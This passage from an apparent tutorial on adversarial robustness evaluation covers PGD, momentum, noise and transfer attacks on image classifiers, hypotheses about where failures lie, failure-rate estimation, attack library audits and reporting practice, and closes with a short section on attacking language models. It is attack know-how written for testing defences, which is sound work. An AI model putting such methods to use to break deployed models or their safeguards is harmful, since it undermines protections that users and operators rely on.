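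The scoring rule should match how people will use the model. If the system classifies each input once and the attacker gets one try, the evaluation should report the average error rate. If the attacker can resubmit an image, one error is enough, so the image should count as a failure if the model misclassifies it on any of the allowed tries. Kassis and colleagues give the examples of a login system that blocks a user after about ten attempts and a spammer who can keep resending the same message.

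## What the examples found say about where models fail

An adversarial example proves that the model is wrong at one point within the perturbation budget. It does not show how large the surrounding failure region is, whether other models share it, or what fraction of the allowed inputs fail. Every attack also reaches some failures more easily than others, so the examples it finds are a biased sample. Several studies have still tried to infer from such examples how failures are arranged around an input.

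### Many maxima with similar losses

Mądry and colleagues took a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses for an image were close together, with no extreme outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The endpoints were about as far apart as two random points in the perturbation budget. For a 28-by-28 image and ε = 0.3, the expected distance between two such points is about 6.9 in the ℓ2 norm, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°, as they would be for random directions. Some perturbations had a negative dot product with the loss gradient at the clean image, so under a linear approximation at that image they would have lowered the loss.

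If all the maxima around an image have similar losses, the model is usually wrong at all of them or at none, so moving from one to another doesn't change the result of a white-box test. The first run already finds a failure on a normally trained network. If every maximum around an image has a low loss, momentum only moves the attack to another maximum where the model is still correct.

Escaping a local maximum does matter when the losses at the maxima are near the point where the predicted label changes. With ten classes, the model must be wrong if the cross-entropy is above ln 10, or 2.30, and right if it is below ln 2, or 0.69. Between these values, the model can be right at one maximum and wrong at another with the same loss. The digit network in the first section had 91.8% robust accuracy after one 100-step run and 89.3% after 20 restarts, so the outcome depended on the starting point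 for at least 2.5% of the test images.

The restarts also cannot rule out a rare, much higher maximum. If none of 100,000 random starts reaches one, the share of starts that lead to it is probably below 3 in 100,000. That many starts would still miss a maximum that attracts one start in a million about 90% of the time. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that other attacks based only on gradients will not find significantly better maxima than PGD. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, later found more failures on their MNIST network than PGD did, even though PGD's endpoints all had similar losses.

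The number of distinct maxima is a poor estimate of the number of failure regions, because several maxima can lie in the same region. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss fell by a constant factor towards the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. If the loss is 20 at both ends and 10 in the middle, a model with ten classes is wrong all along the line, so both maxima belong to the same failure region. If the loss is 3 at the ends and 0.5 in the middle, the line crosses correctly classified inputs, but a curved path of misclassified inputs might still connect the two maxima.

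### The pocket hypothesis

Two maxima with the same loss on a substitute model can have very different losses on the target, so which one an attack finds can affect whether it transfers, even when it makes no difference in a white-box test. Dong and colleagues use this to explain why momentum helps. They argue that different models learn similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also has small exceptional regions, or holes, where it alone is wrong. Iterative attacks without momentum easily fall into these holes, while momentum carries the attack past them to a region where several models fail.

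These local maxima are poor only in that the examples found there transfer badly to other models. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled the substitute model, Inception v3, on every image, and an example that fools only Inception v3 still shows where that model fails.

The evidence for the hypothesis is the higher cosine similarity between successive MI-FGSM perturbations, which Dong and colleagues suggest helps the attack to escape the pockets. However, momentum would produce steadier steps on almost any loss surface. Suppose every gradient were pure Gaussian noise, unrelated to the one before. Successive I-FGSM steps would have an average cosine similarity of zero. In MI-FGSM with μ = 1, the tenth accumulated gradient shares nine of its ten terms with the ninth, which gives the two a correlation of √(9/10), or 0.95. After taking signs, the similarity between the two steps is

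(2/π) · arcsin(√(9/10)) ≈ 0.80.

A high similarity therefore follows from the update rule and reveals little about pockets.

The same noise model shows how much Dong and colleagues' other explanation, a larger ℓ2 norm, could matter. With random gradients, ten I-FGSM steps of 1.6 grey levels typically leave a pixel about 5 levels from its original value. With momentum, the typical distance is √55 steps, or 11.9 levels. Real gradients are more consistent from step to step than random ones, so the actual difference should be smaller.

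Perturbation size cannot fully explain why MI-FGSM transfers better. FGSM moves every pixel by the full 16 levels, the largest ℓ2 norm the budget allows, but transferred less well than MI-FGSM. The ℓ2 versions of the attacks gave the same result. When Dong and colleagues attacked an ensemble and tested the images on a held-out Inception v3, the single full-length step succeeded on 52.7% of images, plain iteration on 65.3% and momentum on 89.7%. Iteration seems to find better directions than a single step, and momentum stops the perturbation from shrinking when the direction varies. These experiments do not show whether momentum also avoids pockets. A more direct test would rescale the plain iterative perturbations to the same ℓ2 norm as the momentum ones before trying them on the target.

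### What two models share

Wu and colleagues looked directly for the part of the gradient that models share. Averaging the source model's gradient over noisy copies of an image brought it closer to the target model's gradient. This held between two VGG networks and from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13. Averaging therefore removes a part of the source gradient that varies between nearby images and that the target model does not share.

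They then plotted the predicted labels of ResNet-34, the source, and DenseNet-121, the target, around one image. One axis of the plot follows G, the ResNet-34 gradient averaged over 1,000 noisy copies. The other follows what remains of the plain gradient g after removing its component along G:

h = g − (g · Ĝ)Ĝ, where Ĝ is G scaled to length 1.

ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 give the clearest example of a failure that one model has and another lacks. A small move along either G or h made ResNet-34's label wrong. A small move along G also changed DenseNet-121's label, but even a large move along h did not.

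The plot covers one two-dimensional slice around one image, and it concerns smoothing, not momentum. It shows directions from the clean image, not the points where attacks end. The plot is consistent with either a small isolated pocket or a large region along h where ResNet-34 fails. It supports the idea that models share some failures and not others, but it doesn't show that the unshared ones are small.

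### Flat maxima

A related hypothesis is that adversarial examples transfer better when the loss around them is flat. It comes from an analogy with training, where some studies find that a model tends to do better on new data if small changes to its parameters barely affect the loss. In a transfer attack, the input corresponds to the parameters, the substitute to the training data, and the target to the new data. If the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the substitute's, an input on a broad peak still has high loss after the shift, but one on a narrow peak may not.

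Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, state this as an assumption: of two adversarial examples for the same image, the one with the smaller maximum gradient norm in its neighbourhood tends to be more transferable. They test it by adding a penalty to the attack's objective:

maximise L(x, y) − λ · max ‖∇L(x′, y)‖₂, with the maximum over points x′ near x.

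Finding the largest gradient nearby is impractical, so the method uses one random nearby point at each step. The penalty raised success rates by an average of 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 points for MI-FGSM across seven target models. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to changing flatness alone, because the rest of each attack stays the same. The penalty can still change other properties of the perturbation, such as its ℓ2 norm.

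Differentiating the penalty requires second derivatives of the loss, which are expensive. Ge and colleagues replace them with the difference between two gradients. If g′ is the gradient at x′ and g* the gradient a short distance α downhill from x′, the update direction becomes

(1 − δ)g′ + δg*, with δ = λ/α.

The table compares the exact and approximate versions with plain I-FGSM, with Inception v3 as the substitute. It gives success rates in percent and the running time for 1,000 images.

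| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.8 | 19.1 | 38.1 | 35.2 | 52 |
| With exact penalty | 39.2 | 30.2 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 470 |
| With approximate penalty | 37.9 | 28.6 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 96 |

The penalty seems to add about ten points, but these versions also compute the loss gradient at the random point x′ instead of at x. This noise injection can improve transfer by itself. The table has no version that uses the random point without the penalty, so it does not isolate the effect of flatness.

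The full attack, PGN, makes the two even harder to separate. It uses momentum and averages the update over 20 random points, which takes 40 gradients per step. Its sampling range extends 48 grey levels either way, three times the perturbation budget, so the flatness it targets is hardly local. With δ = 0.5, its best setting, the update is the average of 40 nearby gradients, which makes PGN a form of gradient smoothing in which half of the sample points lie slightly downhill of the others.

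How far downhill depends on how the code normalises the gradient, as with NI-FGSM's look-ahead. If it divides by the sum of absolute entries, as in the printed formula, a tiny shift is spread over all 268,203 pixel values, so the two gradients would be almost identical and the penalty would disappear. If it divides by the mean absolute entry, each value would shift by 1.6 levels on average. The experiments suggest that the shift was large enough to matter, because transfer improved as δ rose from its lowest values to 0.5. That test kept the sampling and momentum fixed, so it is useful evidence for the penalty. But averaging the two gradients could also explain a peak at 0.5, where they have equal weight.

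Plots of the loss surface are weaker evidence. Ge and colleagues plot the loss along two random directions around adversarial examples for two images, with more in an appendix, and the PGN examples lie on broader peaks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison on four images for a later attack. Plots along random directions can easily miss a direction in which the loss curves sharply. A peak with a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and zero in the other 268,202 looks flat in such a plot, because its average curvature along a random direction is only about 0.004.

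Flatness on the substitute also cannot explain why attacks rank differently on different targets. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, RAP, an earlier attack that raises the loss at the worst nearby point, succeeded on 89.1% of images against a MobileNet, compared with 85.9% for PGN. Against the vision transformer ViT-B/16, RAP succeeded on 23.7% and PGN on 50.7%. An example's flatness on the substitute does not change with the target, so the reversal must depend on the targets too.

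Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, make a theoretical objection. They write the target's loss on an adversarial example as the substitute's loss plus a difference D, and prove an upper bound on the average of D² with three parts:

- the difference between the two models' losses and gradients on clean inputs
- the squared gradient of the substitute's log-probability at the adversarial example
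- the size of its second derivatives there.

Flatness reduces only the last two parts, so a flat example may still transfer poorly if the two models differ too much. Both derivative terms are needed because a peak can have zero gradient and still be sharp. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with sin(x²), which has peaks of height 1 at x² = π/2 and x² = 5π/2. The slope is zero at both, but the second peak has five times the curvature.

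The bound only limits how large D can be, and the true difference may be much smaller, so it does not show that flatness is unhelpful. The theorem also assumes a small ‖δ‖₂², whereas moving all 268,203 values of an ImageNet image by 16/255 gives a squared norm of about 1,056, so the bound may not be very informative for perturbations that large. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives another bound that includes flatness and the discrepancy between models, and treats it as support for seeking flat maxima over several different substitutes. The two papers' findings therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

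A flat point must also have a high loss to be adversarial. When a model is very confident, the gradient at the clean image is almost zero, so the image satisfies the flatness penalty without being adversarial. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes a significant challenge in keeping the maximum high while seeking flatness. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) reports that flat maxima help in its experiments but says the theoretical basis remains underexplored.

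An attack designed to find broad peaks in the loss will mostly return examples from them, so those examples can't show that most of the model's failures lie on broad peaks. This is true even if examples from broad peaks transfer better to other models.

### What fraction of the neighbourhood fails

To measure how common failures are, an evaluator has to sample inputs in a known way. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the probability that a random input from a chosen distribution causes a failure. For an image classifier, they define a margin s(x′), the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the class predicted for the original image. The model fails when s(x′) is zero or more, and the failure probability is

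P = ∫ 1[s(x′) ≥ 0] · p(x′) dx′,

where the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If p is uniform over the perturbation budget, P is the fraction of the budget's volume on which the model fails.

Formal verification only determines whether any failure exists. Webb and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a system such as a self-driving car, because its network will almost certainly have some failures and its makers need to know how common they are.

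The probability is often far too small to estimate by counting failures in ordinary random samples. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw N random inputs from p and calculate their margins.
2. Set a level that a fixed fraction ρ of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the remaining inputs at random until there are N again.
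4. Move each copy through a series of random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions from all the rounds.

With ρ = 0.1, estimating a failure probability of 3 in 10 million takes six rounds with a fraction of 0.1 and a final round with a fraction of 0.3. If N is 1,000 and each copy takes 100 random steps per round, the estimate needs about 600,000 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would need 3.3 million runs on average to find one failure, and hundreds of millions for a precise estimate. Splitting uses no gradients and, unlike an ordinary attack, produces approximately a random sample of the failures.

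If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so the algorithm stops and returns zero when its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. This result is statistical and does not prove that no failure exists. The estimate can also be too low if all the copies climb towards one broad region and lose the inputs that would have led to another.

Tit and co-authors have developed gradient-informed samplers for the same problem. The distributions in multi-level splitting are uniform above each level, so their gradients give no direction. One way to make gradients useful is to sample from a smooth series of densities,

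p_β(x′) ∝ p(x′) · exp(β · min(0, s(x′))).

At β = 0 this is the original distribution, and as β grows it concentrates on the failures. Langevin or Hamiltonian moves can use the gradient of s to reach them faster, and an accept-or-reject rule corrects for the moves' preference for failures. The average of exp((β₂ − β₁) · min(0, s)) over samples at β₁ estimates the ratio of the normalising constant at β₂ to that at β₁. The product of these ratios, starting from β = 0, approaches the failure probability under the original distribution as β grows.

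### Volume and worst-case robustness

An image counts as a failure in robust accuracy even if only a tiny fraction of the allowed perturbations fool the model, so robust accuracy can differ greatly from a measure of that fraction. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel. For a linear margin over 3,072 equally weighted pixel values, uniform noise within the perturbation budget typically has only 1/96 of the effect of a sign attack.

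| Part of the sign attack's full effect needed for a failure | Distance in standard deviations of the noise | Chance of failure under random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9 | About 0.2% |
| 5% | 4.8 | About 1 in a million |
| 20% | 19.2 | Below 10⁻⁸⁰ |

In the last row, a single sign step one fifth the size of the budget finds a failure that random sampling would never find in practice. Robust accuracy and the failure rate under random noise can also rank models in opposite orders. For example, if model A fails on a billionth of the perturbations within the budget around every image, its robust accuracy is 0%. If model B fails on a tenth of them around 5% of images and on none around the rest, its robust accuracy is 95%, but random noise makes it fail 5 million times as often as A.

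The number of failures found by a noisy attack measures neither quantity. A Langevin attack visits inputs in proportion to exp(L/T), where L is the loss and T is the temperature, so it greatly overrepresents failures. Suppose the model fails on 1% of the budget, with a loss of 5 there and 0.1 elsewhere. At T = 1, the attack would spend 58% of its time in the failure region, even if it sampled perfectly. Dividing each count by exp(L/T) would correct this only if the run had reached every part of the budget and neither clipping nor large steps had distorted the sampling. Successive inputs are also close together, so 100 failures in one run may all come from a single region.

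The success rate over random restarts has a similar problem. In the first version of the earlier one-dimensional example, the model fails only between x = 7 and x = 10, but a plain attack succeeds from any start between 4 and 10, a range twice as long as the failure region. In many dimensions the difference can be far larger, because the attack may climb to a tiny failure region from almost anywhere in the budget.

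### Loss curves on Fashion-MNIST

Durgule asked whether the way a PGD run progresses indicates how robust a model is. Durgule trained a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, either normally, with PGD at ε = 0.1, or with PGD at ε = 0.2. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD with three restarts.

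| Training | Clean images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

Durgule then recorded single PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The two adversarially trained models had similar average loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by almost 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish robust models from weaker ones.

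The published curves do not support that conclusion, because they come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two models' robust accuracies are only 2.3 points apart. The similar curves are consistent with that similar robustness. A fair test would compare the curves at ε = 0.2, which Durgule recorded but did not present. The published comparison shows that a loss curve at one budget may not predict robust accuracy at twice that budget, but robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 doesn't predict it either.

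A better reason to distrust an average loss is that it doesn't show how many images the model misclassifies. A mean of 0.4 could come from a model that gives every correct label a probability of 67% and makes no errors, or from one with a loss of 4 on a tenth of the images and almost zero on the rest. With ten classes, the second model misclassifies that tenth.

Durgule reports that the number of steps before the first failure separates the models more clearly. These runs also used ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies imply that about 85% of correctly classified images stay correctly classified under attack for one model and 89% for the other. A large difference in failure times could therefore come only from the images that don't, unless the single runs included temporary failures that the robust accuracy test missed.

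At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. These figures are far apart, although the paper's abstract calls the alignment patterns similar. The two models were about equally robust at the budget tested, so steady gradients are a poor indicator of robustness, at least for this small network. The study used only plain PGD, so it does not show whether momentum would help more on the model whose gradients varied more.

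Robust accuracy at two budgets is more useful than the loss curves for locating the failures. For the model trained at ε = 0.1, PGD found failures at ε = 0.2 but not at ε = 0.1 on about 65% of the test images, compared with 7% for the model trained at ε = 0.2. Training at the smaller budget seems to have left many failures just outside that budget, although a stronger attack might find some of them closer to the original images.

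## Running and reporting the evaluation

An evaluator may want to know how robust a model is, or whether momentum or noise improved the attack. To measure robustness, the evaluator counts every confirmed failure, whichever attack found it and however much compute it used. Comparing attacks has stricter requirements, because each attack needs the same gradient budget and equally careful tuning.

### The order of work

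The following order makes it possible to tell what each change contributed:

1. Fix the threat model, including the norm, ε, the attacker's goal and the attacker's knowledge.
2. Check on a few inputs that the gradients exist and are informative.
3. Tune plain PGD and run it on all the test inputs.
4. Add momentum, first at the same step size and then with the step size retuned.
5. Add noise to the plain attack, and only then try noise and momentum together.
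6. Spend any remaining gradients on restarts or different losses.
7. Keep the best iterate of every run.
8. Take the worst result for each input over all the runs.

The evaluator may need to repeat earlier steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-tested 13 defences, usually began by building a better loss, then chose how to optimise it, and repeated both steps using what the last attempt had revealed. Momentum and noise affect only the optimisation, so if neither helps, the evaluator should revisit the loss.

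The threat model should assume a well-informed attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends that the attacker know at least the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. Carlini and colleagues assume full knowledge of the defence, except for secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract, such as fresh random draws. They also see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so the gradient budget is a rule for comparing attacks and should not be treated as a limit on the attacker.

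Pintor and colleagues check just ten inputs for gradients that are exactly zero or that cause an error. They also compute the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of each input. If the loss changes by 10% or more on average, the surface is too rough, or the model too random, for a single gradient to be reliable. For example, an input with a loss of 0.50 fails this check if the loss at these points differs by 0.06 on average. If the gradient has vanished, the evaluation needs a loss based on the logits. If the surface is rough, gradient smoothing is worth trying early.

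### Matching the cost

A budget of 1,000 gradients per input can pay for very different searches.

| Search | Restarts | Steps per run | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or momentum attack, several starts | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Plain or momentum attack, one long run | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Gradient smoothing | 1 | 50 | 20 |

A Langevin attack computes one gradient per step, so it can use its budget in the same ways as plain PGD. Each search needs its own step size. With a step size of ε/10, a pixel takes 20 steps to cross its allowed interval, so a 50-step run leaves little time for corrections. A 1,000-step run can use a much smaller step size.

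*AttackBench* counts forward and backward passes through the model and stops each attack after a total of 2,000, which allows 1,000 steps if each step uses one of each. This count includes computation that a count of steps would miss. Some implementations of FAB and of the CW attack make two backward passes per step because they compute the gradients of two logits separately. Keeping the best iterate also adds 50 forward passes for the smoothed run, but only ten for ten restarts of plain PGD.

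Tuning can also favour one attack. If an evaluator tries three step sizes for PGD, but three step sizes with each of three values of μ for the momentum attack, the momentum attack has nine chances to do well and PGD has three. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) lists extra tuning and internal restarts among the reasons published comparisons favour attacks that use more computation. A fairer method is to try the same number of settings for each attack on a separate set of inputs, then fix the settings before the final test.

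When measuring robustness, an evaluator can save computation by running later attacks only on the inputs that earlier ones failed to break. This shortcut doesn't work for comparing attacks, because PGD, if run first, would be the only attack credited with breaking the easy inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test inputs correctly before any attack. The evaluator runs three attacks on all of these inputs, and each attack uses 1,000 gradients per input.

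| Attack | Inputs broken | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 430 | 57.0 |
| Momentum | 445 | 55.5 |
| Noise | 438 | 56.2 |
| Any of the three | 462 | 53.8 |

The robust accuracy to report is 53.8%, because an input counts as robust only if it survives every attack. Momentum, the strongest single attack, left accuracy at 55.5%, but 17 of the inputs that survived it failed under another attack. These percentages include only inputs that the model classified correctly before any attack. If the full test set had 1,250 inputs, robust accuracy over the whole set would be 538/1,250, or 43.0%.

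Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-input worst case, although they note that the strongest single attack often comes close to it. Using the worst case also prevents an inconclusive comparison in which each model looks better under a different attack. *AttackBench* builds its reference result the same way, taking the smallest successful perturbation that any of its attacks found for each input, and no single attack matched that reference.

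The combined result does not show that momentum or noise helped. The three attacks used 3,000 gradients per input between them, so the fair comparison is three plain runs with different random seeds. Suppose 400 inputs fail on every plain run and another 60 fail on half of the runs, at random. One run breaks 430 inputs on average, and three runs together break

400 + 60 × (1 − 1/2³) ≈ 453.

Rerunning the plain attack would therefore produce about 23 of the 32 extra failures. Momentum and noise together account for the remaining nine. Those nine are unlikely to be due to chance, because the total for three plain runs would usually fall within about five of 453. If the three plain runs had broken 462 inputs, the evaluator would have no evidence that either change was worth making.

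Momentum's lead of 15 inputs over a single plain run could mean that it broke 30 inputs the plain run missed and missed 15 the plain run broke. Those 15 misses would not show a weakness specific to momentum, since two plain runs would also disagree on about 30 inputs, with each breaking about 15 that the other missed. Reporting which inputs each attack broke, not just the totals, makes this comparison possible.

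### Starting values

These published settings are reasonable places to start tuning.

| Setting | Starting value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Step size, 20 steps | ε/4 | Durgule |
| Step size, 40 steps | ε/10 | Guesmi and Shafique |
| Step size, 100 steps | ε/4, then ε/10 and 2ε | Croce and Hein |
| Shrinking step size, 100 steps | From 2ε towards zero | Xie and colleagues |
| Decay factor μ, accumulated gradients | 1 | Dong and colleagues |
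| Weight on the last movement | 0.25 | Croce and Hein |
| Noise for gradient smoothing, ε = 8/255 | σ = 8/255 | Pintor and colleagues |

A shrinking step size is worth trying before momentum. In *AttackBench*, no attack that ranked first used a fixed step size, and only some of the best attacks used momentum or Adam. Xie and colleagues shrink the step along a cosine curve within each stage of their attack. For a run with a single stage of T steps, the same curve is

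αₜ = ε(1 + cos(πt/T)),

which falls from 2ε at the start to ε halfway through and about 0.29ε after three quarters of the run.

The evidence for μ = 1 comes from transfer attacks. Awad and colleagues report that the original tests of MIG, the momentum attack they used, also found μ = 1 best, with lower success at smaller and larger values. In a white-box test, an evaluator should also try values such as 0.5 and 0.9, because μ = 1 can keep pixels at the edge of the perturbation budget.

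For gradient smoothing, setting σ equal to ε is a natural first choice. Pintor and colleagues used this setting on CIFAR-10 classifiers, and it is close to what worked best for Wu and colleagues in transfer attacks. Halving and doubling σ shows whether the results depend on this choice.

Published settings are less useful for noise on the input itself, since the setting that Jagatap and colleagues used in training adds almost no noise. The evaluator can try noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 times the sign step. At 0.3, the noise reverses a pixel's step only about 0.04% of the time, so it barely disturbs pixels at the edge of the budget. At 1, the last few steps should run without noise. With a true Langevin update, the evaluator should vary the temperature instead.

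### Signs of trouble

If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps or a different step size. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss so far and flag a run as not converged if the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of its total improvement. For example, if the best loss rises from 0.1 to 4.1 over a run, a rise of 0.08 in the last ten steps is 2% of the total, so the run has not converged. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack breaks more inputs.

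An attack's loss curve can flatten before the attack has found the maximum. Croce and Hein ran momentum PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from 2ε to ε/100, on four adversarially trained classifiers. At every step size, the runs tended to level off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached. If doubling the steps changes nothing, the next test should change the step-size schedule, the starting points or the loss function.

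Increasing ε should never make an attack less successful, since every smaller perturbation is still available. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey one, so no model can do better than guessing. An attack with no limit should therefore succeed on every input. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a limit on six published robust classifiers and found that it failed on two to ten of the ten inputs they tried for each model. They consider those models' evaluations unreliable. A run that gets stuck far from the original image is a good reason to try another loss, though it does not prove that the attack missed a failure within 8/255.

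If a transfer or gradient-free attack breaks inputs that the white-box attack missed, that is also a warning that the white-box attack may be too weak, even if it breaks more inputs in total. Random search is an easy way to run this check. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing about a hundred inputs with a few hundred thousand random samples each. If random search breaks any input that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs improvement.

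When results vary with the seed, some inputs fail only from certain starting points. In the worked example, successive plain runs would raise the total number of failures from 430 to 445, then 453, then 456. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts work well. If the tenth start still adds several failures, the evaluator should report how the total grew, because the final total depends on when the search stopped.

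These checks can greatly change a result. Pintor and colleagues re-ran the evaluations of seven published defences on 100 test inputs each and fixed the faults they found. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Vanishing gradients | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
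| k-Winners-Take-All | Rough loss surface | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble of diverse models | Only ten steps | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | Steps too small | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | Steps too small | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

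On three of the seven defences, the lower of the two Auto-PGD figures was 12 to 50 points above the repaired attack's. The repairs did not include momentum. The repairs for k-Winners-Take-All and random input transformations did include averaging over noisy copies, but those attacks also used more steps and kept the best iterate, so noise was not the only cause of the drop. The averaging also took many gradient computations. For k-Winners-Take-All, it used 2,000 samples per step, so a limit of 1,000 gradients would be too low for even one step.

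### What the library actually runs

Two programs with the same attack name may run different attacks. In *AttackBench*, an optimality score of 100% means an attack found the smallest known perturbation for every input. On ImageNet classifiers with an ℓ∞ limit, Auto-PGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in the original code. The AdvLib version used the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 limit, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in the ART library. The ART version used five random starts by default instead of one and ran out of budget before it could try smaller perturbations. Cinà and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to audit an implementation before using it.

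An audit of a momentum attack should cover the normalisation, the units of the step size, the starting point and the returned iterate. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method*, from a library of attacks for Huawei's machine-learning framework, has a problem with each. Its momentum attack sets μ to 1 by default, like MI-FGSM, but divides each gradient by its largest absolute entry instead of the sum of its absolute entries.

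The norm used to scale the gradients can change the direction of a step. Suppose an input has four pixels, μ is 1, and the first two gradients are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−4, 5, 0, 0). The published MI-FGSM uses the L1 norm, so the first pixel's accumulated gradient is 1/4 − 4/9 ≈ −0.19 and the pixel's value decreases. MindSpore's default uses the L∞ norm, which gives 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, so the value increases.

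The same code describes both ε and the step size as fractions of the data range, with defaults of 0.3 and 0.1. PGD scales both by the data range, but the momentum attack scales only ε. On images with pixel values from 0 to 255, PGD therefore moves each pixel by 25.5 levels per step, while the momentum attack moves it by 0.1. After the default five steps, the momentum attack has changed each pixel by at most half a level, although ε allows a change of 76.5. A comparison on such images would make momentum look useless. The two step sizes are the same when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

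The norm setting is also misleading. In the momentum attack, it changes only how the code normalises the gradient, so the attack still has an ℓ∞ limit when the ℓ2 norm is chosen. In PGD, it changes the step, but the code still clips each pixel separately. Five ℓ2 steps of length 0.1 in the same direction give a perturbation of length 0.5, although the stated limit is 0.3. The attack called PGD starts at the clean input rather than a random point, so restarting it on a deterministic model repeats the same run. Both attacks return the last iterate.

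To solve part of the problem, the evaluator can wrap the model in code that records every input and prediction, then use the record to count the passes and recover the best iterate without changing the attack. *AttackBench* does this for every attack it tests. The wrapper must still reject inputs outside the budget, including noisy copies and look-ahead points. Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing new attack code on a model known to be vulnerable. The earlier one-dimensional example is a quick check for a momentum attack, since the run with μ = 1 should reach 7.5 on the seventh step.

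### What to report

A report should contain enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the attacks and see what each one added:

- the norm, ε, the pixel scale, and the attacker's goal and knowledge
- which inputs the evaluator tested, and the model's accuracy on them before the attack
- the loss, number of steps, restarts and step-size schedule of each attack
- the value of μ, how the attack normalises gradients, and whether momentum acts on gradients or positions
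- the distribution and scale of the noise, where the attack adds it, and whether it stops before the end
- the forward and backward passes per input, and the number of settings tried during tuning
- the library, its version and the iterate it returns
- the failures found by each attack, by all of them together, and by plain reruns at the same total cost
- the variation between seeds
- robust accuracy at several values of ε
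- the scoring rule, if the model is random.

For the worked example, the main result could read: "At most 53.8% of the 1,000 initially correct inputs are robust. Three attacks with 1,000 gradients each broke 462, and three plain runs with the same number of gradients broke 453."

An evaluator can measure robust accuracy at several values of ε by running the attack separately at each one or by searching for the smallest successful ε for each input. *AttackBench* runs this search with ten trials per input. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has an upper and a lower limit, then narrows the gap between them. With 1,000 gradients in total, each trial gets about 100 steps.

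*AttackBench* also identifies each test input by a hash, a short code computed from the input's contents, so others can confirm they are using the same images. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the source code, the trained model and a single command that runs the defence on an input. They mention one re-evaluation of published defences in which rebuilding them took five times as long as testing them. They also prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks with default settings.

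### Language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Because a token can only be swapped for another token, not changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can, the small steps, Gaussian noise and projection used on images do not carry over directly. Carlini and colleagues also note that discrete input makes language very different from images. Gradients can help identify swaps that might raise the loss, but they describe the effect of small changes to the numbers that represent a token, and a real swap may be a large change with a different effect. Cinà and colleagues warned in 2025 against relying on ready-made attacks without thorough validation, especially where safety or regulation is at stake. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, but the warning applies to language models too, because a fixed set of automated attacks may find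 no failures either because the model is robust or because the attacks are poorly suited to it.
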